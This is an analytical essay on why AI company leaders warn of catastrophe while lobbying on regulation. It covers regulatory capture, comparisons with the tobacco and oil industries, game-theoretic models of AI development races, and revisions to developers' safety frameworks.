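The California and Illinois laws require large developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves, as the leading developers were already doing voluntarily. The Massachusetts proposal, which goes well beyond those frameworks, has had more difficulty advancing. If the voluntary frameworks helped determine how strict the laws were, developers gained considerable influence over legislation just by writing the frameworks. But this pattern comes from only a few states, and legislators had other reasons to start with existing company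 practice, such as the lack of an agreed alternative.

It's also unclear how far experiments on pollution and eggs apply to AI. Inspectors can measure chimney emissions, but most voters can't tell a strict AI safety framework from a lax one, which could make them easier to reassure or more suspicious.

The finding about whole industries matters more for AI because it affects who has an incentive to join. Suppose the pledge in the worked example lowers the chance of a law only if every company signs. A company that refuses saves 10 but puts the chance back up to 50%, which costs it 20, so it should sign. If the pledge works almost as well with one company missing, that company can let the others pay. Meta's refusal to sign the EU's code of practice, and xAI's decision to sign only one chapter, suggest that these companies either expected little benefit from acting together or thought the others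 would provide it.

### Immature science as a reason to wait

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that safety research itself can work against oversight. They borrow a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu made in 2003 when writing about file-sharing software. Companies can reduce the burden of law by avoiding existing rules or by changing upcoming ones. Wu saw software mainly as a way to avoid rules and lobbying as the main way to change them. Yew and Judge think technical work on AI safety can also be a way to change them.

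Yew and Judge's central example is testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published frameworks based on "if-then" commitments, under which the developer will add certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability. Anthropic models its levels on the biosafety levels used in laboratories. Yew and Judge compare these frameworks to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a wildfire has no fuel left. In this comparison, the company has already put its own rules in place by the time legislators act.

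The companies have also cited the immaturity of risk evaluations as a reason for caution about legislation. In 2023, OpenAI told US officials that government should concentrate on maturing these evaluations, which it called "nascent". In 2024, during the debate over California's SB 1047, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that this immaturity "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yet by 2025 Anthropic called its evaluations "strong evidence" of what a model can do, and OpenAI called its own "science-backed".

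It looks convenient for a company to treat tests as good enough for its own rules but not for the law. An innocent explanation is that a company can correct a bad test within weeks, while a legislature may take years. The tests may also have improved between 2024 and 2025. But a developer that argues this way should become more willing to accept binding tests as the science matures. Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts evaluations in 2026 is consistent with that. OpenAI has moved only as far as annual audits.

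Yew and Judge give a similar example from privacy. Some techniques let a company train a model on people's data without collecting the data in one place, which can protect users. In 2021 Google told the EU that developers who used such techniques would find it difficult to "demonstrate compliance with dataset requirements" in the draft AI Act. Google was using one protection for users to argue against another. It also asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the Act because of its importance to innovation, and the final text exempts much of it.

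Yew and Judge's claim is about the political effects of safety techniques. They don't argue that the techniques are ineffective or that companies describe them dishonestly, which limits how far their claim supports the reputation explanation. A researcher may build a test because she is frightened of what the model can do, and a lobbyist at the same company may cite it as a reason to postpone a law.

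### Warnings as a weapon against rivals

The opposite charge is that developers exaggerate the danger to get regulation. It draws on the economic theory of regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this idea to technology. A regulated company has far more at stake in each rule than any one voter, so it puts in more effort. Regulators also lack the expertise to write detailed rules for a new technology, so they turn to the industry for help. Dickinson concludes that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench the companies that already dominate it.

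Dickinson would rather rely on existing general law, such as liability for causing harm. A large developer that wanted no new rules would say the same. Fear of regulatory capture can be a reason to distrust companies that ask for regulation, but other companies can also use it to argue against new rules.

The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how sincere and selfish people can end up supporting the same law. In the American South, Baptists argued on moral grounds for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, and bootleggers profited from those laws because they could sell alcohol illegally while the shops were closed. On this view, people who fear an AI catastrophe are the Baptists and the large AI developers are the bootleggers, although a developer's leader might be both.

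A company can profit from a regulation it has to obey if the regulation hurts its competitors more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. Suppose a safety law makes every developer spend $10 million a year on paperwork and testing. That is 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion, but half the revenue of a company that earns $20 million. The large company might gladly pay if the law drove the small one out of business.

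Companies can behave the same way for opposite reasons. Innes and Sam (2008) suggest that a company may voluntarily cut pollution to discourage environmental groups from lobbying for tighter standards, or to bring about tighter standards that its rivals will struggle to meet. It may also want to avoid lawsuits, boycotts or inspections.

The main American AI bills would be a poor way for large developers to crush small competitors, because they mostly don't apply to small competitors. SB 1047 covered only very large models, and SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with high revenues. Such laws give small rivals an advantage, because the rivals avoid costs that large developers have to pay. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points out that SB 1047 sought only basic documentation and review from the largest companies, and much of the industry still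 fought it "with all their might". OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, so the charge that they wanted regulation to crush small competitors fits their conduct in 2024 badly.

Like SB 1047, Altman's 2023 proposal to the Senate, for licences above a capability threshold, would have left most small companies alone. This weakens one possible defence of the charge, that these companies opposed SB 1047 because it spared small firms and would have welcomed a law that didn't. Altman's proposal might have hurt companies trying to cross the threshold, such as a well-funded start-up about to train its first frontier model, and a slow licensing agency could have protected OpenAI from such a challenger. This version of the charge is more plausible, though by 2025 OpenAI was arguing against the approvals that would have provided the protection.

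Anthropic is a harder case because it has supported several of the bills. It already employs safety researchers and publishes reports on its models, so a law requiring these things might cost it less than it would cost xAI or Meta. A firm can gain this kind of advantage even over large rivals. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of health and safety standards with a formal model, sets out conditions under which firms seek stricter standards on their own products, and shows how they get them by selectively providing scientific information to regulators. Anthropic's support for safety laws is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems. Support for a rule that cost Anthropic more than it cost its competitors would be better evidence.

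Even if Anthropic does benefit from the laws, that wouldn't make them bad. Closing the shops on Sunday could reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers profited from it. But a company with an interest in the outcome may push for the version of a law that hurts its rivals most, rather than the one that prevents the most harm.

### Counting capture in the news

The most systematic attempt to record the industry's influence on AI regulation is by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms that can enable capture, in five groups:

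- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations;
- conflicts of interest, such as officials who move to jobs in the industry;
- market power, such as setting technical standards without other interested parties;
- evading or misinterpreting laws;
- influence on knowledge and public debate, such as funding research or playing down harms.

The mechanism in the last group that comes closest to the reputation explanation is "ethics washing", which means posing as a guardian of ethics or safety without doing anything meaningful about either.

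The researchers then read 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms. Team members had collected 25 of the articles, and the other 75 came from Reuters coverage around the global AI summits and the EU negotiations between October 2023 and March 2025. Two people labelled each article independently and then settled their differences. Their initial labels matched exactly for only 21 articles and had no mechanisms in common for 35.

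Birhane and colleagues state that their study does not measure how much capture occurs and cannot show whether the mechanisms changed any regulation. There are other reasons not to treat 249 as a measure of the industry's power. The broad definition includes ordinary lobbying and breaches of copyright or privacy law that may have had nothing to do with influencing a regulator. The results also depend on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the team had collected but in only 3% of those from Reuters.

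The study is more useful for its findings on the arguments made against regulation. The most common, found in 16% of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation, followed closely by complaints about red tape. Appeals to national interest, such as the fear of falling behind in an AI race, were also frequent. The argument that companies can regulate themselves was among the less common. If developers made safety statements mainly to avoid laws, we would expect that argument to come up more often. However, the sample ends before the events of 2026, and it covers large technology companies such as Amazon and Apple whose leaders have said little about catastrophe.

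### The comparison with oil and tobacco

Birhane and colleagues say that many of the AI industry's tactics mirror those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. Tobacco is the best-documented case. In January 1954 the leading US cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in hundreds of newspapers. They said they accepted an interest in people's health as a basic responsibility and believed their products were not injurious, and they promised to pay for research into smoking. In 2006 a federal judge found that the major companies had deceived the public for decades about the harms of smoking.

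From the late 1970s onwards, scientists at the oil company Exxon made projections of global warming that turned out to be largely accurate. For years afterwards, the company publicly emphasised how uncertain the science was.

Birhane and colleagues cite research on the tobacco industry's methods, which include legal preemption, threats, financial incentives and substituting one policy for another. Some of these have counterparts in AI. AI companies or their backers have campaigned for a federal law to override state laws, Altman briefly threatened to leave Europe, and OpenAI recommended annual audits instead of evaluations every four months. But these methods don't prove bad faith, since many honest organisations prefer federal law to state law or propose a milder version of a bill.

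The comparison fails on the central point because tobacco and oil companies denied or minimised the harm their products did, whereas several AI leaders warn publicly about the harm theirs could do. To act as these leaders do, the cigarette makers of 1954 would have had to say that smoking might kill a large part of the population, ask the government to look into it, and keep selling cigarettes. That would have been strange and arguably worse than denial, but it wouldn't have been the same deception.

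Courts and historians could also show that tobacco companies lied, because internal documents contradicted their public claims. Nothing comparable has come to light about AI leaders' warnings. In a 2022 white paper for EU officials, which it did not publish at the time, OpenAI asked for narrower rules but did not suggest that it thought its warnings about future AI were false.

A narrower comparison may still hold, because a company can warn about a distant catastrophe while saying little about harm it is causing now. Some critics think that talk of extinction serves to distract from problems such as bias and invasion of privacy. A company can also warn about AI in general while concealing something about a particular model, and former OpenAI staff have complained that OpenAI restricted what they could publish about risk.

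### Is extinction a good advertisement?

The usual objection to the reputation explanation is that it would be odd for a company to promote itself by warning that its technology could cause human extinction. A company that wanted to look responsible could talk about testing and privacy without mentioning extinction.

Public opinion strengthens the reply in one way and weakens it in another. In a UK survey published in 2025, one of several that Birhane and colleagues collect, 72% of respondents said they needed stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. A 2025 analysis of 2,000 responses in another study found that 68% highlighted risks to privacy and civil rights. Pew Research found in 2023 that 60% of Americans would be uncomfortable with the use of AI in their own health care. If people worry mostly about matters like these, warning them about extinction won't reassure them. But because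 so many are already uneasy, a leader who admits to some danger loses less than the airline would, and may gain by seeming candid. These surveys don't show how people weigh regulation against its drawbacks, or how they react when an executive warns of catastrophe.

If warnings about AI's dangers were good for business, we would expect the heads of the largest technology companies to have copied them, but most did not. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. In 2023, Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips for training AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

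One explanation for this difference is commercial. Microsoft and Amazon had large businesses to protect. OpenAI and Anthropic were new and needed investors and researchers to believe that they were working on the most important technology in history, and warning that a product might end the world also implies that it is powerful. This "hype" theory probably explains some of the attention that the warnings received. It doesn't explain Google DeepMind very well, since Demis Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction even though Google, one of the world's richest corporations, had owned his company for nine years.

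Altman's record is the most useful because it is long and has changed direction. He warned about superhuman AI in 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, so he wasn't promoting its products, though the warning may have helped him find its first staff and donors. In late 2023, when OpenAI was famous and valuable, he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. The only drawback he specified in a September 2024 essay about the future of AI was disruption to jobs. OpenAI was raising more and more money over this period, so the hype theory would predict more warnings rather than fewer. Concern for the company's reputation explains the softer tone better than it explains the original alarm. Altman's warnings became stronger again after the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, but he then had both new evidence of danger and a public embarrassment to address, so the timing doesn't show which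 motivated him.

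## Does competition force safety-minded leaders to act against their words?

Leaders who believe their own warnings might still build dangerous systems if each thinks stopping alone would only let a rival take the lead. Two leaders said nearly this at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. When an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why coordination should be so hard.

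This race explanation is hard to test because a reckless leader can also say that competition left no choice. Game theory can help show when a cautious leader would race, and what else a leader in that position should want.

### Two firms and a shared catastrophe

Suppose two firms each choose whether to race or hold back. If at least one races, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which both lose D. If there is no catastrophe, a lone racer wins 100 and the other firm gets nothing, while two racers can expect 50 each. If both hold back, there is no risk and each gets 30.

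In this example, a firm's rival is racing, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% whether or not the firm races too. Without a catastrophe, the firm expects to gain 50 if it races and nothing if it holds back. Racing is therefore worth 40 − 0.2D and holding back is worth −0.2D, where D is the loss from a catastrophe. The firm does better by 40 if it races, however large D is.

D does not cancel if the rival is holding back. Racing alone is then worth 80 − 0.2D, and holding back is worth a safe 30. The size of the catastrophe therefore changes the game:

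| | D = 100 | D = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 30 each | 30 each |
| One races alone | 60 for the racer, −20 for the other | 0 for the racer, −80 for the other |
| Both race | 20 each | −40 each |

With D = 100, each firm does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 20 each, although they would get 30 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back won't solve it, because each firm gains by breaking the promise.

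With D = 400, a firm that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too, since racing alone is worth 0 and restraint is worth 30. Mutual restraint is now stable, but mutual racing is too, because each firm expects to lose 40 by racing and would lose 80 by dropping out alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each firm lacks assurance that the other will hold back. The game becomes a stag hunt at D = 250.

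A leader who says that AI might end humanity is claiming that D is enormous. If that claim is right, the prisoner's dilemma probably doesn't describe that leader's position, and good evidence that rivals had stopped would be enough reason for the leader to stop too.

If a second racer raises the risk from 20% to 30%, perhaps because two rushed projects can go wrong in more ways than one project can, joining the race is worth 35 − 0.3D. At D = 400 that is −85, while staying out is worth −80, so the firm should stay out even though its rival is racing. The risk cancels out of the comparison only if the firm's own entry doesn't add to it.

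At D = 400, joining stops being worthwhile once it adds about 9 percentage points to the risk. If D were 10,000, an extra 0.4 points would be enough. "Someone else will build it anyway" is therefore a much better excuse for a leader who fears a costly accident than for one who fears extinction.

### How much safety a team will give up

Real developers can also race with more or fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

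Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. If its enmity is 1, the team gets 0 when the rival succeeds, the same as in a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of the enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1 (full safety). With a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams each choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. But if the enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions. A leader's dread of a particular rival's success can therefore matter as much as the number of rivals.

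In this model, information about capabilities makes disaster more likely. The chance rises from a half to two thirds if the two teams with an enmity of 1 know their own capabilities, or everyone's. A team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

In the model, however, each team chooses its precautions only once, so it cannot respond if a rival slows down. The model also assumes that only the winner's precautions matter, so a careless team that loses does no harm.

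### When the loss cancels out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) builds a model around the cancellation in the two-firm example. Two players decide when to deploy AGI, and the winner takes everything or nearly everything. Waiting allows more safety research, which raises the probability, π, that the system is aligned. Deploying costs I and brings a prize worth V if it goes well. If it goes badly, both players lose D.

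With no prize for coming second, the player who deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other expects −(1 − π)D. The terms in D cancel, so a player prefers to go first when V exceeds I/π. But going first has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy at an expected loss because they expect to lose more by coming second.

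Suppose I is 10 and π is 80%. A player then wants to deploy first once the prize exceeds 12.5, whatever D is. But deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 37.5 when D is 100, or 112.5 when D is 400. A worse catastrophe therefore leaves players just as willing to race, and widens the range of prizes for which they race at an expected loss.

The weak point is that Tan compares only going first with coming second. Tan leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys because, in Tan's view, the race has already begun and the opponent will accelerate by default. In a model for RAND, a US policy research organisation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) let players choose whether to race at all. Tan reports their finding that mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. They still expected incentives to keep favouring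 acceleration. Tan's result therefore applies to a race that nobody can call off, and algebra can't establish whether the real race is like that.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a disaster short of an existential one, will not slow the race unless it leads governments or developers to change the rewards. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is a partial test of this prediction. OpenAI unilaterally paused some of its training, and within two months both Amodei and Sam Altman were calling for a joint slowdown, which is more than one would expect from Tan's model. But OpenAI also released a much more capable model in that time, and by early December the developers had not agreed on any limit.

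### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed.

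In the model, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI until their number passes a critical level. Beyond that level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, "so they may as well participate" and hope to win. This is the choice between −40 and −80 in the two-firm example. The school presents this reasoning as an explanation of why some AI leaders warn of catastrophe while investing billions in development.

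More resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of competitors. Below that number, extra resources can make development safer because a firm has enough for both speed and safety, so limits on computing power could make development less safe. Nobody has the estimates of the prize and the danger needed to tell whether the real industry is above or below the critical number.

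A year earlier, one of the three had reached a different conclusion about how the number of competitors affects risk. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions improve its chance of winning, but the loosest developer determines the risk for everyone. In this model, risk can be highest with just two rivals. With ten, loosening restrictions slightly hardly changes who wins, so developers are less tempted to do it. Whether breaking up the industry would make it more dangerous therefore depends on whether firms must fund safety and speed from the same budget.

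Polborn's other main result is that in every stable outcome in which firms don't randomise, they all choose the same restrictions, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others. A firm that is stricter than the loosest one lowers its own chance of winning without making anybody safer, so it loosens its restrictions too. If this is right, we can't tell a sincere leader from a reckless one by the products they build.

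### Seeing a rival stop

Competing firms may be able to stop racing if they can observe and respond to each other. In their July 2026 paper, Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is high relative to the profit from further development, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race ends at a predictable point. If they find out too slowly, each can keep the other racing, in which case disaster is certain to come eventually.

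The outcome also depends on trust, meaning how strongly each firm believes that its rival is rational rather than a "crazy type" that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. At this level, increasing transparency can at first make things worse, because a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second.

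Two months later, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) modeled firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Danger arises when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety. Firms can race, or they can follow a strategy called "pacing", in which a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader pauses at a chosen distance ahead of safety until safety research or its rival reaches the same level. Only racing is stable when the hazard is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and both are stable in between. Firms in the model care only about their own profits, so it shows that even selfish firms can restrain themselves without a government.

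Secret models make pacing harder because a firm whose new capabilities become visible only after a delay can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This is consistent with the 2013 finding that information is dangerous. A leader may cut corners if it learns that a rival is close behind, but it has a reason to stop if it sees that the rival has stopped.

A leader who says "we have no choice" is claiming that rivals would carry on regardless, or that nobody could tell if they stopped. A leader can partly address the second problem by letting outsiders inspect the company's models. Anthropic and OpenAI offered evaluators access in September 2026, which is what the race explanation would predict, provided the evaluators can see unreleased models.

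People may race even when the theory gives them less reason to. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate pay, but built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The risk was private, so it could not cancel out as in Tan's model. The paper attributes unsafe development to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, and not to appetite for risk alone. Participants had much less at stake than chief executives, but the experiment is some evidence that competition affects people in practice as well as in theory.

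### What a trapped leader should want

If competition makes cautious and reckless leaders build in the same way, they should still differ in the laws they want. In the two-firm example with D = 100, a law that made both firms hold back would raise each firm's payoff from 20 to 30. With D = 400, the payoff would rise from −40 to 30. A leader caught in a race should therefore welcome rules that bind every firm, and want them more the worse the catastrophe would be.

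The law could work without severe penalties. At D = 100, a fine of more than 40 for racing, if it were certain to be imposed, would make restraint the better choice whatever the other firm did. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita likewise told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because "common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety".

Some firms in the example would oppose the law:

- If D is below 50, both firms expect more from racing than from mutual restraint. A leader in this position does not think the danger is very great.
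- A firm that expects to win may oppose it at a higher D. With D = 100, a firm with more than a 62.5% chance of beating its rival would rather race than have the law.

Neither firm is forced to race, because each would rather race than have everyone hold back. If a leader opposes a rule that covers every rival, that is therefore evidence against the race explanation. The leader might also oppose the rule because they think it would not reduce the danger, but that is the policy-disagreement explanation, which doesn't involve competition.

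Several of the companies' positions fit the prediction. Altman asked for licences in 2023, Elon Musk backed SB 1047 in 2024, and Anthropic supported SB 53 and the Massachusetts evaluations. By late 2026 OpenAI was calling for mandatory national rules.

OpenAI's conduct in between is hard to explain by competition. It opposed SB 1047, even though the bill would have bound the large American developers alike, so OpenAI would not have lost ground to Google or Anthropic by obeying it. In 2025 OpenAI also wanted federal law to override state rules when there was no strict federal standard to replace them. A leader who badly wanted common rules would not start by removing the existing ones. Google's opposition to SB 1047 and to the Massachusetts bill raises the same difficulty for Hassabis, if he had any say in it. Anthropic's policy chief criticized New York's RAISE Act, which counts slightly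 against Anthropic by the same test.

The test is imperfect because none of these bills limited the speed of development. A law about publishing safety plans relieves little competitive pressure, so a leader trapped by competition might not care much about it. Still, that would explain indifference to the bills better than lobbying against them. We would also expect such a leader to complain that the bills were too weak, but the companies that opposed SB 1047 mostly complained that it went too far or that a state was the wrong body to pass it.

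A trapped leader should also be willing to share the winnings. If a lone winner in the two-firm example had to give its rival half of the 100, racing alone at D = 100 would be worth 20, less than the 30 from mutual restraint. In Tan's model, equal sharing removes the incentive to deploy first. A "windfall clause", under which a developer promises to give away part of any extraordinary profits, could remove some of that incentive. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that firms gain most from joining one when the competition is most dangerous. An offer to share with rivals would be good evidence that a leader felt trapped, because someone who simply wanted to win would not make it.

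Liability could also help if it fell only on the developer who deployed an unsafe system, since the loss would no longer cancel out. Tan calculates that the suicide region would disappear only if the developer risked forfeiting twice D. No company could put up that much if D is the cost of a global catastrophe. But a smaller deposit, forfeited if the developer deployed without an independent safety certificate, would still discourage some unsafe deployment.

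### The argument from China

An American law cannot stop a laboratory in China from training a model. If a leader fears a Chinese rival, the law makes the leader's firm hold back while the rival races. In the two-firm example, this leaves the law-abiding firm worse off by 40, so even a leader who races only because of competition might oppose the law.

Companies have often used this argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples from their March 2025 submissions to the White House. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state AI rules could undermine national security. Google wanted federal preemption to create a framework that would protect national security and help American AI thrive. Anthropic supported efforts to strengthen American dominance and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment.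 Amodei had told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries.

Abiri thinks the case for sacrificing regulation depends on three assumptions: that deregulation produces a lasting lead, that safety rules seriously slow innovation, and that racing ahead makes the country safer on balance. He rejects all three. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. An advantage that disappears so quickly is a weak reason to give up safeguards permanently. But the narrow gap could also be a cause for concern, because in the 2013 model a close rival tempts a leader to cut precautions.

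How much a rule would slow a company down matters more for judging its lobbying. Suppose an American firm in the two-firm example faces a Chinese racer, and a safety rule cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 49%. That lowers its expected payoff by 0.8. With D = 400, the rule would be worth having if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points. A developer is unlikely to lose its lead by publishing a safety framework or undergoing an annual audit, so competition with China is a weak reason to oppose either. It is a better reason to oppose a licence that could delay a release for months, or a limit on training that applies only to American companies.

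Chinese developers also have rules to follow. Regulations from July 2023 require generative AI services to undergo security assessments, file their algorithms and adhere to "core socialist values". The government dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft, and Reuters judged the final text "far less onerous". The rules focus heavily on content and may not restrain a dangerous training run, but American companies still can't say that their Chinese rivals are unregulated.

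Fear of Chinese competition evidently doesn't force a developer to oppose rules like SB 53 and the Massachusetts evaluations. Anthropic supported both while OpenAI resisted them, although the two companies face the same Chinese competitors and have warned about them in similar terms.

Competition also doesn't explain the timing very well. The success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek around the start of 2025 may help explain why Altman had become less supportive of regulation by that May. But China was still competing in September 2026, when OpenAI endorsed mandatory national rules and cited a jump in AI capabilities as its reason.

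Companies also use the argument against rules that have nothing to do with catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that OpenAI has used it against restrictions on training with copyrighted material. Abiri cites Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Because a company can use this argument against almost any rule, we learn little from it about why the company dislikes a particular one.

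A leader who sincerely worries about a rival the law doesn't cover should try to extend the law to that rival, for example by supporting international verification. Anthropic and OpenAI did this by endorsing the July 2026 petition on pacing AI. Their endorsement is better evidence for the race explanation than either company's warnings about Beijing.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

Competition has also changed what developers promise. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out how it handles its models' most dangerous capabilities. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, the company wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism. The full passage, in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, adds that the company would first:

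- rigorously confirm that the risks had actually changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- assess that the adjustment did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This threshold is far higher than the one for catastrophic risk in California's SB 53.

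The third condition restates the cancellation argument. OpenAI may loosen its safeguards if the rival has already created the danger and OpenAI would add little to it. In the two-firm example, this holds only if a second racing firm barely raises the risk. Under a strict reading, the condition would seldom be met, because two poorly protected models give criminals more opportunities than one, but OpenAI makes that judgment itself.

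The fourth condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but that developer's conduct can still affect how careful OpenAI has to be. If every company adopted the same clause, one reckless release could lower standards across the industry, much as in Polborn's model. SB 53 provides some protection because it requires a developer to justify such a change publicly. OpenAI has since issued a separate document on legal compliance, in which it says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

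Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause on its own. It said instead that it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

This resembles half of the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's September model, where the leader pauses and the follower catches up. In the other half, firms that are level also pause when they are close to the limit of what is safe. A developer that pauses only when it is ahead can keep going as long as it thinks the race is close, so in a close race every developer can keep going.

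A leader trapped by competition might make both changes, since keeping a promise to stop alone would hurt the company and may achieve little if rivals carry on. But a leader who wanted to race anyway would also find the new wording useful, so we can't tell from the texts which kind of leader wrote them. The original promises were evidence of sincerity because they applied even when keeping them would hurt the company, and the revisions removed much of that burden.

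Conditional promises can still be useful. In a stag hunt, a promise to hold back if a rival does gives that rival the assurance it needs to hold back too. OpenAI's clause is less helpful because it allows the company to loosen its safeguards if a rival is careless, but doesn't commit it to slowing down if the rival is careful. Anthropic's June 2026 offer to slow down or pause if others verifiably did the same is closer to the kind of promise that helps.

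### Is racing in a developer's interest at all?

The race explanation assumes that a company does better by racing than by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny this, even for the likely winner. They write mainly about countries, but they say racing is in no actor's interest, and most of their reasoning applies to companies too.

Some critics of an AI race accept, for the sake of argument, that AGI is near and would let whoever controlled it dominate everyone else. They argue that even then, solving alignment would remove only one of several dangers. Someone could misuse an obedient AGI to seize power, or a frightened country could start a war to stop a rival from getting one. AI could also upset nuclear deterrence by helping a country find its enemy's hidden missiles and submarines. Laws and treaties against such dangers require time and public debate, and racing reduces both.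 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that a race would divert resources from safety research and encourage secrecy.

Their most awkward point for safety-minded developers is that a company that races in order to do safety research at the frontier reduces the value of that research. Much safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, which achieves little if competition keeps the developer from stopping when the answer is yes. And if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work before the next one replaces it.

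Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the dangers of racing into a payoff table. A lone racer gets 4, mutual restraint gives each player 3, and a player who holds back against a racer gets 0. To reflect the dangers, they lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by racing whether the rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). Showing that a race is more dangerous than people think therefore doesn't make it rational to drop out. They also need to show that the prize is smaller than it looks, or that holding back affects what the rival does.

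They give reasons to think the prize is smaller. A developer may need to be far ahead to dominate its rivals, and a large lead is hard to keep. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, and that only the top level protects against the best-resourced governments. A government that expected to lose could steal the winning model or attack the data centre. In the two-firm example, cutting the lone winner's prize from 100 to 60 makes mutual restraint stable even at D = 100.

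The rival's response may matter more. A payoff table treats the rival's choice as fixed, but a developer that speeds up gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Suppose the rival is certain to race if the developer races, but might hold back if the developer does. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival does the same exceeds 36% when D = 400, or 80% when D = 100. So the leaders who fear AI most should need the least assurance that rivals will follow before they slow down.

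Whether even 36% is realistic depends on who the rivals are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If any of these could take the lead, restraint by cautious developers would achieve little. But few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, and the heads of several of them have said publicly that they would slow down together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say with confidence what a developer should do if it were certain that its rival would race, but they think such certainty is implausible.

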